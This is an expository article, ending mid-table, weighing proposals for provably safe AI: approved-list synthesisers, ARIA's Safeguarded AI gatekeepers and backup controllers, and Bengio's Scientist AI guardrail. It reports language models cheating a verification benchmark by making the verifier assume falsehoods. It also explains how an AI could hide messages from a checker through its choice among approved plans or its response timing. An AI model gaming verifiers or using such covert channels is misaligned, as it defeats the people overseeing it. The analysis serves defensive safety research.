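| Specification | What the world model must describe | Who judges what is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every sequence on a forbidden list | The machine and its chemistry | Whoever writes the list |
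| Makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and its chemistry | Whoever writes the list |
| Makes nothing harmful | The machine, living things and what people do with the product | The author of the formal definition of harm |

Either list makes the software easy to specify. The program compares a requested sequence with the list and sends it on or refuses it. Proving that the program does this requires no world model.

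A proof about the molecules needs a world model. If the machine gets each letter wrong with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, a strand of 1,000 letters contains an error with a probability of at most 1 per cent. The claim that the machine makes only approved molecules is therefore false, and the engineer must instead prove an upper bound on the probability that it makes anything else. The engineer must also show that nobody can send instructions to the chemical valves without going through the program.

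A machine that checks a forbidden list only for exact matches accepts slightly altered versions of the listed sequences, as well as any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two. An approved list excludes all of these, but it also blocks every new vaccine candidate until someone approves it.

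Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up, and that they were not proposing to determine automatically which sequences are safe for humans. Their paper is less clear, because it also describes a biochemical design AI that would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". That sounds much more like the third specification, so critics had some reason to read the paper that way.

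The specification "makes nothing harmful" is far more demanding, because the world model would have to describe how every possible sequence might affect human bodies, crops and ecosystems. One participant in the discussion pointed out that software has the same problem. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but proving that it never harms another computer would also require knowing every undiscovered bug in every server it might contact, since a series of harmless-looking requests could trigger one.

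### Dickson's objections

In his 2024 criticism, quoted earlier on the Perseverance Mars lander, Andrew Dickson describes what a proof about the physical world would require. He lists four challenges that arise before or during the proof, and a fifth about using it.

He first objects that proofs work on symbols, not on the world. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent, which is a valuable improvement but far from a guarantee of landing safely.

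He adds that the worst threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. If the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of cells and the length of time, simulating one body for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much.

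Even a perfect simulation needs a starting point, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure one. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and scanning one brain would not be enough because the virus could infect anyone.

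His fourth objection is that AI will help too late. He accepts that AI is getting better at proving theorems, but he sees little sign that it will soon help build models or write specifications. He expects major help only from a superintelligence, and he expects many of the threats to arrive before then.

Finally, the owner of a synthesiser can check that a proof is valid, but not that their machine matches the one it describes. Checking is even harder for a chatbot's user, because the chatbot runs on someone else's computer. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspections.

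### How well the replies work

Defenders reply that Dickson attacks specifications nobody needs. This is a good answer for the synthesiser, because an approved list removes the need to simulate a human body or measure its starting state, and still prevents a rogue AI from ordering an unapproved virus. The list gives less protection against a mistake by the biosafety board.

Over-approximation is a more general answer, because a model that allows more than can really happen need not simulate anything in detail. The heater proof holds for every starting temperature up to 50 degrees, so nobody has to measure the exact one. Similarly, a weight on an ideal spring has constant total energy, so an engineer who knows an upper limit on that energy doesn't need to calculate the weight's path to work out how far it can travel.

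The approved list is a crude over-approximation because it treats every unlisted sequence as harmful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a less crude one, a test for viral proteins that might enter human cells. The finer the distinction between harmful and harmless sequences, the more biology the model needs. Dickson is right that the model would need an enormous amount of biology if the machine were free to make any harmless sequence, but he wrongly assumes that a useful machine needs this freedom.

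Dalrymple and colleagues also allow another reply, that a guarantee can be a sound bound on the probability of failure. Dickson answers that even guaranteeing at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is not very interesting, given the harm a single failure could do.

A low probability of failure is less useful if an attacker can raise it. For example, a filter that wrongly accepts only 1 in a million randomly chosen sequences gives little protection, because an attacker will look for the sequences it wrongly accepts. By contrast, an attacker who has to guess a secret key of 128 random bits, and makes a trillion guesses a second for a year, has about a 1 in 10 billion billion chance of success. That bound is almost as good as a proof of impossibility, as long as the key stays secret and guessing is the only way in.

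None of these replies fully solves the problem of matching a proof to a machine. Tamper sensors and manufacturing records would make a false match less likely, but the owner must then trust the sensors and records. Any guarantee about hardware therefore still depends partly on inspection.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro went further in reply to his critics, writing that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees "a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds for a system". *Provably safe systems* similarly uses the theorem to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

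Gödel's completeness theorem is about first-order logic, the standard language for mathematical axioms. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which they are all true. Gödel showed that a statement can be proved from the axioms if it is true in all their models. A safety property may be true of one real system but false in other models, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof.

In the heater example, suppose the axioms allow a rise of 1 to 3 degrees per step, and the controller turns the heater on whenever the room is at 48 degrees or below. The room's actual heater never adds more than 2 degrees, so the room never passes 50. But the axioms also allow a heater that adds 3 degrees, which would take the room from 48 to 51. The room is therefore safe, but these axioms aren't enough to prove it. An engineer could add the axiom that the heater adds at most 2 degrees, but would need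 evidence about the heater to justify it.

The paper's argument also relies on every computer having only finitely many states. For a single, fully described computer that follows fixed rules, this does guarantee that a proof exists, because someone could in principle list every state the computer can reach and check each one. This reasoning doesn't require Gödel's theorem. But the list may be impossibly long, since the number of possible states of just one kilobyte of memory has 2,467 digits. It would also describe only the computer, not an attacker who opens its case. Finiteness doesn't guarantee proofs of statements about all finite systems either, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no system of checkable proofs can cover exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures.

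If memory is unlimited, even a fully described program can be safe without the standard axioms of mathematics being able to prove it. For example, a controller could search for a contradiction in those axioms and overheat the room only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the room is safe forever. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the room is safe.

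Omohundro gives a more practical example. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so cryptographers take their existence as an axiom. A login system may be secure today even though nobody can prove it without this assumption.

His argument that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident is stronger. If designers have a good reason to believe that their system is safe, they can try to turn that reason into a formal proof, which he estimates would be only about 4 to 10 times as long as an informal one. The work on seL4 is loosely consistent with this estimate, since the proof took five times as much effort as the design and programming, not counting general tools. His argument is a good reason to design systems with proofs in mind, but it doesn't show that every safe system will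 have a proof.

### AI that writes verified programs

Dickson's prediction that AI would help too late is his easiest objection to test. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine language models to write programs that provably meet them. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

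| Language or tool | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny finds many proof steps automatically and uses ordinary mathematical numbers. Verus programs must also handle the limits of machine numbers, such as overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worst in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics rather than programs.

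In an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the code is already written and the model only has to help the verifier prove it. The best result on this set rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model about a year later. All the models together reached about 96 per cent.

These models are now more than a year old, and AI has continued to improve at formal proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that leading systems prove more than 90 per cent of the statements in miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, though university-level competition problems remain harder. *AlphaProof Code*, with 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, suggests that AI can also handle work much larger than the benchmark tasks, which typically need fewer than 100 lines of code.

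Bursuc and colleagues had to block several ways for AI models to cheat on the benchmark, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, which makes it accept anything. They also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. Roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language, so in about a quarter of the successes the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that writes Dafny programs with GPT-5.5, therefore counts separately how many programs pass the verifier and how many also behave like a reference program.

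So Dickson was too pessimistic about software. AI became useful for proving that software has no security flaws well before any superintelligence, and those flaws are among the most important openings for a hostile AI. But he had expected AI to get better at proving theorems, and was mainly concerned about modelling and specification. The evidence on specification supports him, since the faulty specifications came mostly from automatic translation and from people who had left something out. The evidence on modelling is missing, since none of these benchmarks tests whether AI can build a sound model of a virus in a human body.

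Another problem is that people may be unable to check a specification written by AI. A comment in *provably safe ai*, an online collection of posts, gives the example of asking one AI to formalise "no-one can fly this plane into a building" and another to write software that provably meets the result. People wouldn't need to trust the second AI, because a checker examines its proof, but they would need to trust the first, whose definition of "fly into a building" may be as hard to read as a neural network. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's wish to keep specifications under human control, but it also means that specifications can't become much more complicated than people can read.

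### Grades for provable compliance

| Proposal | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program extracted from the adding network | W5 | S3 | V9 |
| Synthesiser software with an approved list | W5 | S3 | V9 |
| Complete synthesiser with an approved list | W3, with W4 as the aim | S3 | V9 if someone completes the proof |
| Synthesiser that makes nothing harmful | W3 at least, but no adequate model exists | S6 | None so far |

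The adding program and the synthesiser's software reach W5 because their specifications concern only inputs and outputs. As with the neural networks, a claim about the program running on a real chip reaches only W3. A proof about the complete synthesiser needs models of its valves, chemicals, sensors and case. People could write these models by hand for experts to audit, which would give W3. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for W4, but if Omohundro adds assumptions such as molecular chaos as axioms, the proof from physical law will include steps supported only by experiments.

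Most of the rules the paper proposes for the near future belong at S3, including expiry dates, restricted areas and approved lists. The paper also imagines a top-level meta-contract that encodes basic human values. This contract would need S6 or S7, and nobody has drafted one. If AI wrote parts of a specification and people audited all of those parts, the specification would be at S5.

The verifier reaches V9 when a sound program checks the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. A short proof such as the one for addition could reach V10, but Tegmark and Omohundro don't require proofs that people can read, so their agenda relies heavily on the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to block many ways of cheating, which shows that a small, correct checker is not enough. The recipient must also make sure the AI hasn't added an assumption or changed the statement to be proved.

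## Safeguarded AI: checking proposed actions before they take effect

Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to run only programs that come with a proof. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead drafters of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants a similar check on AI systems that run physical operations such as a power grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after a checker has accepted a mathematical argument that the system is safe enough. This was the founding plan of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research.

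### World model, specification and certificate

Engineers and scientists first write a world model with AI assistants. The assistants extract measurements from spreadsheets and drawings, propose equations from scientific papers, and submit every addition as a patch, as programmers do with shared code. People review each patch before it enters the model. Dalrymple limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability. This seems wise because the proof can't reveal a mistake in the model.

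Dalrymple wants a common language for these models so that people can connect them. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the epidemic may have to feed into a model of the grid. The language must also allow nondeterminism, so that a model can leave open when a particular cable will fail, even if years of records justify a probability distribution for tomorrow's demand.

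Next, the people affected agree on a specification, with AI systems helping to turn their wishes into formal statements. Dalrymple gives this example:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Both halves of the comparison use the same weather, faults and other circumstances. Suppose the world model contains 10,000 equally likely ways a day could go. If the controller does nothing, someone gets hurt in 50 of them. The AI prevents all 50 accidents but causes an accident in 2 of the other cases. Only those 2 count, giving a probability of 2 in 10,000, so the AI fails the specification even though it reduces accidents from 50 to 2.

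A controller that does nothing always passes a specification that only requires it to do no worse than doing nothing, so engineers need a second specification for how well the system must perform. They also have to define "doing nothing" for a power grid that human operators would otherwise run.

A different AI system then proposes a policy, the rule that chooses the actions. If the verifier finds situations in which the policy fails, developers can add those situations to the policy's training. Once the policy is good enough, an AI searches for a certificate, an argument that a simple program can check. The certificate must show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below the agreed limit for every starting condition the world model allows.

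Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step with probability at most 1/3, and otherwise cools by 1 degree. The specification is that it should never reach 50 degrees. An AI proposes scoring each temperature T as 2^(T − 50), so that 50 degrees scores 1, 49 scores 1/2, and 40 scores 1/1,024. Warming doubles the score and cooling halves it. The expected score after one step is therefore at most 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 times the current score, so the score never grows on average.

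This bounds the risk. A room at 40 degrees scores 1/1,024, and reaching 50 scores 1. If the chance of ever reaching 50 were above 1/1,024, the average score would have to grow, which it can't. The chance is therefore at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, however long the system runs. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists a version of it among possible certificates. Finding the right formula can be very hard, but the checker only has to confirm one inequality.

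As with proof-carrying code, the check does not depend on trusting whoever found the certificate, so Dalrymple allows the AI that searches for proofs to be far more capable than people. The checker should be simple enough for people to verify formally. If it accepts the certificate, the system may go into operation.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a revision from August 2024, expresses less confidence that AI will find such proofs. It also allows a record of a randomised calculation to serve as a certificate. The checker can then confirm that the calculation followed an approved method, but the guarantee may be only asymptotic.

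### Proving only that the system can still recover

Proving that a complicated controller will always be safe may be too hard, so the "black-box simplex" scheme uses two controllers. An advanced controller does the ordinary work, and a simpler backup takes over when necessary. Before each action by the advanced controller, the checker must prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

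The car from the section on neural networks shows how this works. It travels at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop, and makes ten decisions a second, so it moves 1 metre between decisions. A barrier blocks the road. The advanced controller is an unverified neural network, and the backup brakes until the car stops.

- At 15 metres from the barrier, the network proposes to carry on. This would leave 14 metres, so the checker agrees.
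- At 11 metres, carrying on would leave exactly 10. The backup could still stop the car, so the checker agrees again.
- At 10.5 metres, carrying on would leave 9.5. The car wouldn't have hit anything yet, but braking would no longer prevent a collision. The checker refuses, and the backup brakes with half a metre to spare.

The proof is by induction. The car starts in a position from which the backup can stop it, and every action the checker accepts leaves it in another such position. If the checker refuses an action or runs out of time, the backup takes over from a position already proved recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on how the network makes its decisions.

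The example treats checking as instantaneous, but in practice the car moves while the checker is working. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, therefore has the checker look at least two steps ahead. Critics had complained that guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann answers that the advanced controller needs only a short guarantee if the system checks the controller again at every step.

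This is a good answer, but someone must still prove that the backup keeps the car safe until it stops. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10, and a car proved safe only on dry roads could collide. The engineer can always assume a wet road, but this makes the car more cautious.

The proof also becomes weaker if recovery is only very likely, which is all that Dalrymple requires. The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each accepted action may leave a one-in-a-million chance that the backup would fail, the chances can add up to 3.6 per cent over the hour. The simple proof can't rule out a risk that high, though the real risk may be much smaller because the backup will rarely have to act.

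Some systems can't easily reach a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off a power grid itself causes harm. An AI can't undo emailing a secret to a stranger, so the checker would have to prove directly that irreversible actions like this are safe.

### When the world differs from the model

As in Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for a self-driving car, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model's predictions, and the backup takes over if the two differ in a way that matters for safety. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play entirely in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how large the approximation's error can be, but a monitor could detect real balls bouncing differently than the simulation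 predicts.

If engineers proved the backup safe in the same world model, a warning that the model is wrong also casts doubt on the backup. The car's monitor might detect the wet road only when the brakes start to slip. ARIA's 2024 revision therefore calls for a backup that is safe in more situations, even if it does its task less well. The backup should rely on as few of the model's assumptions as possible.

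### Checking the actions of a language-model agent

Gatekeepers can be used before anyone has built a model of a power grid. For example, a language-model agent might read a company's files, send emails and pay invoices by sending commands to other programs. A gatekeeper can check each command before it runs and block any that break a formal rule.

Suppose the company wants to keep customer data internal. An engineer might translate this into the rule "after opening a file labelled 'customer', the agent may send email only to company addresses." The checker has to store only one fact, whether the agent has opened such a file, so an engineer could prove that the checker enforces the rule whatever the language model does.

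Translating a policy into logic is much less reliable than enforcing the resulting rule. The agent could paste customer data into a web form, which the rule doesn't mention, or find customer data in a file that nobody labelled. The rule would also stop the agent from answering a customer who asks for their own data. A second AI could draft the rules from the company's written policy, but someone would have to check whether they allow actions the policy forbids or block actions it permits.

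Any test of such a checker should count the useful actions it blocks as well as the violations it prevents. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 break the company's policy. If the checker stops 9 of these and 5 per cent of the other 990, it blocks about 50 useful actions.

The guarantee also depends on every command passing through the checker. The 2026 security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, mentioned in the Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, show that developers must check a system's isolation rather than take it for granted.

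### What ARIA has changed since 2024

ARIA's original programme had three parts, and it has since revised all of them.

| Part of the original plan | Purpose | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A language for world models, specifications and certificates | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 22 projects |
| Software and interfaces | Tools to store models, check certificates and help people review them | £14.2 million | ARIA widened the scope |
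| Machine learning | AI systems that build models, search for proofs and produce safe policies | £18 million | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers in use, for example in energy or medicine | Part of the £59 million | ARIA cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

The tools count as one part, although ARIA funded the theory and the software separately. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) announced 10 to 16 awards for theory, but ARIA lists 22. Many of the funded projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announced three to six teams to work on the software and interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue.

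The machine-learning money was meant for a single non-profit organisation with strict security. Dalrymple had worried that a method for making AI follow any specification would also help people with bad specifications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explained why the agency had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

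The applications part began with nine research teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In 2026 ARIA decided to let these projects finish but not to proceed with a second phase, in which teams would have put safeguarded systems into physical operation. ARIA had hoped that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, but it acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that progress in AI has proved this wrong.

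Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, succeeded Dalrymple as its director, and he remains a technical adviser. Her new plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, also no longer relies on an international agreement. Dalrymple had modelled the developers of advanced AI as players in a game. Under his assumptions, they could keep an agreement to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if the route to safety took less than 15 years and the guarded systems produced more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Ammann now considers a timely international consensus of this kind less likely, and wants to make society more resilient instead.

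ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Each team must produce software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate "red team" attack the results. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

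The results ARIA describes from the original applications are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines move through them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to apply the approach to physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but the current projects resemble the work on seL4 more than Dalrymple's power grid. These projects are more likely to produce something useful soon, but they will provide less evidence about whether anyone can write a sound world model of a grid.

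### Can a guaranteed system compete?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises several objections to these proposals. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that he says about a million developers use. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates in AI safety claim too much for it.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model, which has a few billion of them. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees are about the formal world model, which contains small neural networks at most. The simplex scheme supports her reply because it works with an unverified controller. However, Dalrymple's 2024 plan also proposed turning a powerful AI model into a network that a verifier could handle, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that part.

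He also objects that a world model merely moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. He would rather ask directly which disasters could happen and why. Ammann replies that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. A monitor can then test some of them while the system runs.

Even someone who fully believes a proof has reason to check whether its assumptions still hold. The guarantee for the car holds as long as the brakes work as the model assumes, and the monitor looks for evidence that they don't. In the comments on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds praised monitoring but added that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which overlooks this use.

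His argument about competition is harder to answer. He doubts that explicitly written software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, people will keep using unguarded systems, and someone will still have to deal with their risks. He also doesn't think it helps to build AI only as a tool that answers questions, because a user can turn it into an agent with a short loop of code that asks which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot, and repeats.

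A gatekeeper can handle the loop as long as the robot accepts only checked actions, but it can't handle a user who connects the same AI to a different robot. ARIA's own reason for changing course supports Hatfield-Dodds here, because a gatekeeper offers little protection against dangerous AI that anyone can obtain without one.

Dalrymple had planned to answer the rest of the objection with an experiment to show that a learned controller with a proven safety bound could outperform uncertified ones in a simulation of some important system. The cancelled machine-learning part was supposed to produce that controller. Ammann instead argues in the essay that although each guarded system would be narrow, the same method could produce many of them, for electricity, water, transport and supply chains. Safer infrastructure would also give rogue people or AI systems fewer ways to do damage.

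Hatfield-Dodds found this inconsistent. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware", meaning a product that its makers announce but never deliver, and asked for a demonstration. Another participant replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests.

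That was a fair reply in early 2025. Since then, ARIA has dropped the physical demonstrations that would have tested the claim most directly. The cybersecurity projects may show that AI can make verified software much cheaper, but Hatfield-Dodds expected some progress there. He said at the time that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda.

### Human psychology and hidden messages

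A participant who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. An AI might achieve its aims by persuading people, and a proof about a power grid won't cover how an engineer responds to the AI's advice.

One way to model people is to let them do anything they physically can, like the visitor who may open a window in the heated room. Any proof then holds whether or not an AI talked them into what they do. Such a model is sound but often too permissive to be useful. For example, if any operator may switch off the power at any moment, we can rarely prove that the lights stay on.

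Ammann's essay largely leaves these cases out. She doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also doesn't recommend it where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. The critic had asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could prove its answers are sound, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

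Critics also worry about messages hidden in approved outputs. Suppose an AI plans the maintenance of a power grid, and 1,024 plans meet the specification. By choosing one of them, the AI can send a hidden message of 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 100 independent yes-or-no choices, it can send 100 bits, enough for 12 letters at 8 bits each. The checker would approve the plan because it is safe for the grid.

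Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then either give the one correct answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit. Engineers could make many tasks fit this rule by asking for the cheapest plan and choosing the alphabetically first one if several cost the same. But proving that no cheaper plan exists is usually much harder than proving that a plan is safe. If uniqueness is too difficult to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can convey.

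Another participant combined this rule with the assumption that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits, and proposed allowing the AI to be used at most N times. Nobody knows a safe value for N. A thousand one-bit answers could spell out a message of 125 characters, and a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year.

The participant also pointed out that an AI might convey information through the time or energy it takes to answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each answer can carry another 10 bits, even if the answer itself is proved unique. The system could release every answer after the same fixed delay, but the world model must then include the delay and everything else an observer can measure. The seL4 team faces the same difficulty with timing, except that here the sender may be trying to find what the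 model omits.

### Grades for Safeguarded AI

| System | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's complete design | W3 if experts audit the whole model | S3 for physical limits, S5 if AI drafts a definition of harm | V9 with sound certificates, V6 to V8 with estimates |
| Car with a backup controller | W3 | S3 | V9 |
| ARIA's cybersecurity projects | W3, or W5 for inputs and outputs alone | S3 | V9 if the teams complete their proofs |
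| Rule checker for an agent's commands | W5 | S3 | V9 if someone proves the checker correct |

The 2024 revision gives its own grades for the machine-learning part, W2 to W4 for world models and V6 to V9 for verifiers. The ranges are wide because ARIA meant to try several methods. Dalrymple insists that people review every patch, which fits W3. A system with thousands of AI-generated models that nobody had read in full would drop to W2.

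The specification could in principle rise above S5 to S6 if communities wrote a comprehensive account by hand of which harms matter and how much risk they accept. Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 wouldn't be enough by itself, because its meaning depends mostly on the word "harmed", which somebody still has to define.

The scales don't account for the monitor or the backup. Two controllers could both be graded W3, S3 and V9 even if one would brake when its world model failed and the other would keep going.

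## Scientist AI: bounding the probability of harm over many theories

In Safeguarded AI, people review the world model that the gatekeeper uses. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, instead considers the case where several theories of the world fit the data and nobody knows which is right. He proposes an AI system that gives each theory a probability and blocks an action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. He calls it Scientist AI because it is meant to explain and predict events without having goals of its own.

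### Three theories about a heater

Suppose an agent wants to switch on the heater in a room at 46 degrees. Passing 50 degrees counts as harm, and this will happen if the heater suddenly adds 5 degrees. The system has three theories about the heater:

| Theory | Weight (probability that the theory is true) | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Good heater | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Worn heater | 0.25 | 0.01 |
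| Faulty heater | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The average risk is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0232, and most of it comes from the least likely theory.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the average to a vote in a committee where one unknown member is right. The others may outvote that member, so it is safer to go by the most pessimistic member whose theory is plausible. The paper therefore uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories, which we can call the cautious maximum.

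The method ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The faulty-heater theory has a weight of 0.05 and the combined weight is 1, so it counts as plausible if α is 0.05 or less.

- With α = 0.05, the cautious maximum is 0.4.
- With α = 0.1, the faulty heater drops out and the cautious maximum is 0.01.

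If the guardrail blocks any risk above 0.02, it blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second. The evidence about the heater is the same in both cases, but the choice of α determines whether the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.1, the supposedly cautious maximum is less cautious than the average, which would have blocked the action.

### What the theorems prove

As data comes in, the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to the new observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose the heater runs ten times in a cool room and never adds 5 degrees. The weight of the faulty-heater theory falls from 5 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. If the heater had added 5 degrees the first time, that weight would have risen to 86 per cent.

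One of the paper's theorems covers independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier ones. It assumes that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 as data accumulates. The theorem also gives a rule for estimating risk that, after enough data, stops underestimating the true risk. The rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. For the heater, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.02, so the rule selects the faulty-heater theory and its risk of 0.4. But the theorem gives no way to tell how much data is enough.

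An AI system that acts also influences what it observes, so its data is not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of the true theory's weight ever dropping below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. The proof uses a supermartingale, a score that never grows on average, like the one for the heated room in the previous section. The score here is 1 divided by the true theory's weight.

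So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, the true theory always stays on the plausible list with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the cautious maximum never underestimates the true risk, even at the first decision.

Suppose the faulty-heater theory starts with a weight of 0.05 and we want 95 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.0025. With α = 0.002, the theory is on the list at first and the guardrail blocks the action. After ten normal runs the theory drops off the list, and the cautious maximum falls to 0.01. Dropping it would be a mistake if the heater is faulty, but a faulty heater has only a 0.6 per cent chance of ten normal runs in a row.

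The remaining 5 per cent counts towards the total risk, so if the guardrail allows an action because the cautious maximum is 1 per cent, the theorem guarantees only that the overall risk is at most 6 per cent. A smaller δ would lower this figure but would also require a smaller α, and so a longer list of theories.

### When no theory on the list is true

The most important assumption in both theorems is that the true theory is on the list. If it is missing and the data is independent, the weight moves to the theories that predict the data best, which may still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the real heater adds 5 degrees only when the mains voltage jumps, and none of the theories includes voltage. The good-heater theory will fit nearly all the data, but its risk of 0.001 will be too low when the voltage jumps.

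One answer is to include every theory that someone could write as a computer program. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, takes this approach and gives shorter programs higher starting weights. If each additional bit halves the weight, a theory that takes 100 bits has a starting weight of about 1 in 10³⁰. For 95 per cent confidence, α would then have to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

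Such a low cut-off also keeps absurd theories on the list. One such theory might be that the heater works normally until midnight and then adds 5 degrees at every step. No observation made before midnight counts against this theory, so the guardrail would always block leaving the heater on overnight. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions, but they haven't shown how much this would help.

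Keeping rival theories can also be useful. "Harm means that the room passes 50 degrees" and "harm means that the thermometer shows more than 50" fit the data equally well while the thermometer works. If α is small enough, both stay on the list. The guardrail can then block an agent that tries to put the thermometer in ice, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm. It has to block the first attempt, because afterwards the false readings would favour the wrong theory.

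### The exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. A lever's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes. The agent prefers levers with high rewards, which are also more likely to cause an explosion.

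Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all start with the same weight. This is few enough for a computer to calculate all the weights exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns and compared four guardrails. Each guardrail blocked levers whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

| How the guardrail estimates risk | Result |
|---|---|
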